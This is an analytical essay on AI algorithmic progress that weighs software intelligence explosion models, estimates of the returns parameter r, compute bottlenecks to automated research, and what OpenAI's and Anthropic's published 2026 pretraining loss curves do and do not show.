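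### Could a new approach improve suddenly?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes draws the more alarming conclusion that researchers quickly get close to the limit of whatever approach they are using. He takes the slow improvement of core learning methods since the Transformer as a sign of this.

That sounds like an argument for gradual progress, and Byrnes loosely associates it with Christiano, but it doesn't account for changes of approach. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to eventually replace language models. If researchers quickly near the limit of the new approach too, these systems could go from barely working to extremely capable before governments or rival companies have time to respond.

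Byrnes thinks two differences from language models would make the change faster still. The new systems wouldn't get their abilities from a large body of training data, so nobody would have to spend years collecting and filtering text. A good implementation would also need very little compute, so researchers could test new versions quickly. Both are predictions about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and the history of language models can't support either.

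There is some evidence against the claim that approaches reach their limits quickly. Studies of image recognition give a different picture, as Byrnes acknowledges they might. Convolutional networks became 44 times more efficient between AlexNet and EfficientNet, so the approach was still far from its limit in 2012. The Transformer may have matured quickly because it could use Adam, residual connections and normalization, which came from years of work on other networks. An approach that couldn't use these tools might take much longer to mature.

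Compute could also provide some warning, because an inefficient version of a new method should work on a huge cluster before anyone makes it efficient enough for a cheap machine. Companies with such clusters would then see useful but expensive results first, much as Christiano expects. The warning would be short if the method also improved quickly on small machines, as Byrnes predicts.

### When AI does the research

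Forecasters now worry more about automated research than about a lone inventor. If AI systems can improve AI software, the better software provides more or better automated researchers, which improve the software again. If this process rapidly accelerates progress without much growth in hardware, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

Whether it happens depends partly on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate this:

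r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Ho explains the same quantity, r, differently in the Epoch AI review. Doubling the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling the systems' efficiency doubles the research they do each month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If r is above 1, the doublings speed up. If r is below 1, they slow down, even with AI doing all the research.

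Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Ho notes that several of them assume efficiency grows about 3× a year, while his own best guess is 10×. On a logarithmic scale, 10× is about twice as much growth as 3×, so using his figure would roughly double r and make an explosion look much more likely. But Ho thinks the estimates also err seriously in the other direction, because they leave out the growth of training compute as a source of measured progress.

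### The argument that compute would run short

A scale-dependent method's advantage grows when companies use it to train much larger models. This growth counts as progress in algorithms, even if researchers have discovered nothing new. An estimate of r that attributes the whole gain to research effort is therefore too high for a period when compute stays fixed.

Davidson illustrates this with an invented figure for mixture of experts. Suppose the method saves 1.1× when researchers discover it, and 4× after training runs have grown a thousandfold. Using the 4× to estimate what the discovery would have achieved without larger runs would give a value about fifteen times too large on a logarithmic scale.

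Compute can also limit discovery. Josephson argues that researchers needed large experiments to find and test the most valuable advances. For instance, Noam Shazeer's multi-query attention reduces memory use. It seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, because memory wasn't yet a major problem, but the saving became important with larger models.

Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, similarly says in a remark Ho cites that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas are useful only at large scale. Ho suggests that training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have wasted time, although the same kind of training later greatly improved much larger models.

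Josephson reports an earlier objection from Davidson, who argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Davidson noted that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though the world was running fewer frontier-scale experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more compute than most researchers have ever had.

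Careful small experiments can reveal methods that will do well at scale, but they can also mislead. Gundlach and colleagues could see the Transformer's steeper improvement in very small models, though they already knew which method to test. Small experiments with the Muon optimizer wrongly suggested that it would fall behind AdamW in large models. Automated researchers could run many small tests, but they would still need some large ones to learn which extrapolations to trust.

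Josephson expects export controls on chips to slow progress by making large advances harder to find and test, but not to stop it, because smaller improvements would continue. DeepSeek-V3 shows how hard it is to judge the effect of such limits. Its developers had restricted access to chips and still built a leading model, but the methods that helped them most, such as mixture of experts, work best at scale.

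### How much does the correction matter?

Davidson accepts that scale dependence makes an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small. The thousandfold growth in the mixture-of-experts example builds up over many years. When a company compares its new methods with those from a few months or a year ago, compute has grown much less in between, so the measurement contains much less of this error.

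In Davidson's example, also with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It then calculates how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match the new model. To remove the effect of the larger budget, it repeats the comparison with a smaller model that uses the 2026 methods and the 2025 budget:

| Comparison | Compute with 2026 methods | Compute with 2025 methods | Gain |
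|---|---|---|---|
| At the 2026 budget | 3 × 10^25 | 10 × 10^25 | 3.3× |
| At the 2025 budget | 1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5× |

On a logarithmic scale, the corrected gain is about three-quarters of the original one. That is indeed a modest change, but it can matter a great deal if r is close to 1. Suppose research inputs tripled over the same period. The original gain gives

r = ln(3.33)/ln(3) ≈ 1.10

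and the corrected gain gives

r = ln(2.5)/ln(3) ≈ 0.83

In the simple model, correcting r from 1.10 to 0.83 turns an acceleration into a slowdown. Each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% less time than the one before at r = 1.10, but about 15% more at r = 0.83. If the original estimate had been 2, the corrected one would still be about 1.5, and the forecast would hardly change.

Davidson is guessing how companies make these measurements, and asks them to publish both versions. The corrected calculation holds the size of the compared models fixed, but the researchers who found the 2026 methods probably had more compute for experiments than in 2025. Unless the formula's research inputs include that compute, even the corrected r will be too high for a world in which hardware stops growing.

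On the other hand, past discoveries may depend on scale partly because companies expected to get more compute every year. That gave researchers a reason to favor methods that would help in larger runs. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that help at the current size, and might find more of them than the historical record suggests. Ho accepts that such methods may exist but suspects they are hard to find, since otherwise people would already have found them.

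The bottleneck may also be weaker for improvements in data, which were the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's experiments. Ho suggests that automated researchers might make rapid progress just by building better tasks for reinforcement learning. Nobody knows how much progress this could produce, or whether better data also helps more in larger runs.

After weighing these points, Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely, though still possible. He expects automated research to speed up progress and sees roughly a 15% chance of an improvement of five orders of magnitude in a single year.

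### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the feedback into separate links. They ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more human researchers or training compute. In a simplified notation, their condition is

s + c·k > 1

Here s is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when algorithms are already 1% more efficient. The constant k is the percentage gain in AI capability from 1% more efficiency, and c is the percentage increase in the rate of improvements from 1% more capability. In most industries, estimates of the equivalent of s are well below 1, because the easiest improvements come first. If s is 0.6, for example, c·k has to exceed 0.4.

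A shortage can weaken any of these links. If experiments need scarce chips, smarter AI systems won't speed up research as much, so c falls. The same happens if AI can write code but people still have to choose which ideas to pursue. A lack of good training data or training compute can limit how capable the next model becomes. The feedback might therefore be strong for a while and then fade.

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate from real data, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest an average gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

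Because the gains compound, 9% per point makes research about 5.6 times as productive over 20 points, while 15% makes it about 16 times as productive. But Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the figure has been rising recently, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. They also warn that AI could become much better at narrow research tasks without improving as fast at the wider range of work that affects the economy.

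### OpenAI's falling loss

In November 2026 Pachocki published pretraining losses for OpenAI's models, partly to help companies agree on limits for AI development. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average, over all tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI reports that a later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham at METR, got their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the data. On those lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

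The exact ratio depends on how one fits the trend. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. All these figures describe a marked acceleration, which could naturally be read as evidence of a major new idea.

The dates fit fairly well with gw's less dramatic explanation that OpenAI was catching up after two years of trouble with pretraining. The loss began to fall faster around the time of a model known as Spud, in about March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming together. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time to scale up at least once more.

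If that account is right, the earlier of METR's two slopes understates the pace of research because OpenAI wasn't yet using all it had learned, and the later one overstates it because the company was catching up. From late 2022 to November 2026, the two slopes imply an average fall of about 0.05 a year. That is roughly twice the earlier rate, so progress would still have accelerated, but by much less than the change between the two slopes suggests.

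Some of the fall could also come from training on more or better code, since OpenAI's test text is code. Raschka expects some future gains to come from this sort of work, such as deciding how much code to include in the training data.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, discusses possible problems with the measurement. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve might be an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer one packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even when the model is equally good. Without a correction, this could hide progress before 2025 and make the later trend look more unusual. It wouldn't explain a steep fall in loss among models that share the newer tokenizer.

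### Why capability followed a different path

GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but its pretraining loss was nearly the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 also had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning.

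Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up earlier, at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a coding test in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions, which may be why progress there didn't speed up.

The timing also differed between companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's speedup to research help from AI agents, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, the spread of one method from company to company could look like a series of separate accelerations.

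Conversely, the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 doesn't show up as a new break in the overall capability trends. Techkoll describes a hypothesis from three METR researchers that could explain this. Models also differ in how well they use long answers, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays almost the same. OpenAI may have improved mainly this skill in some periods and mainly pretraining in others, so that capability rose fairly steadily while loss fell unevenly.

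This limits what a forecast of loss can predict. Ivanov found that open models keep improving at a fixed loss, but about half as fast. The finding may not apply to leading companies, especially if a limit on loss pushed them to invest more in reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that Anthropic has raised this concern.

### Anthropic's curve and the missing compute figures

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, 2026. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. That fits gw's account, in which a company that had no long delay would have less catching up to do, better than it fits the idea that one new discovery suddenly changed the whole field. The two companies used different test data, so the sizes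 of their changes aren't directly comparable.

Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing. The loss curves don't show whether AI is already contributing. AI systems could have found some of the improvements behind the 2026 fall in loss, or done the engineering that made larger runs possible, but the curve would look the same if people had done that work.

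Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without the compute figures, one can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs, or calculate a compute-equivalent gain. Even the total improvement is hard to express in compute, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the irreducible loss of its code sample. If the irreducible loss is zero and Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154 applies, GPT-4's methods would need about 3 times as much compute to lower the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76. With an irreducible loss of 0.6 and Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.093, they would need about 1,200 times as much.

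To narrow this range, OpenAI would have to train small and medium-sized models with its 2025 and 2026 methods and publish each model's loss and compute. Repeating the runs with the older training data would show how much of the gain came from data. These experiments would also produce both numbers that Davidson asks companies to publish.
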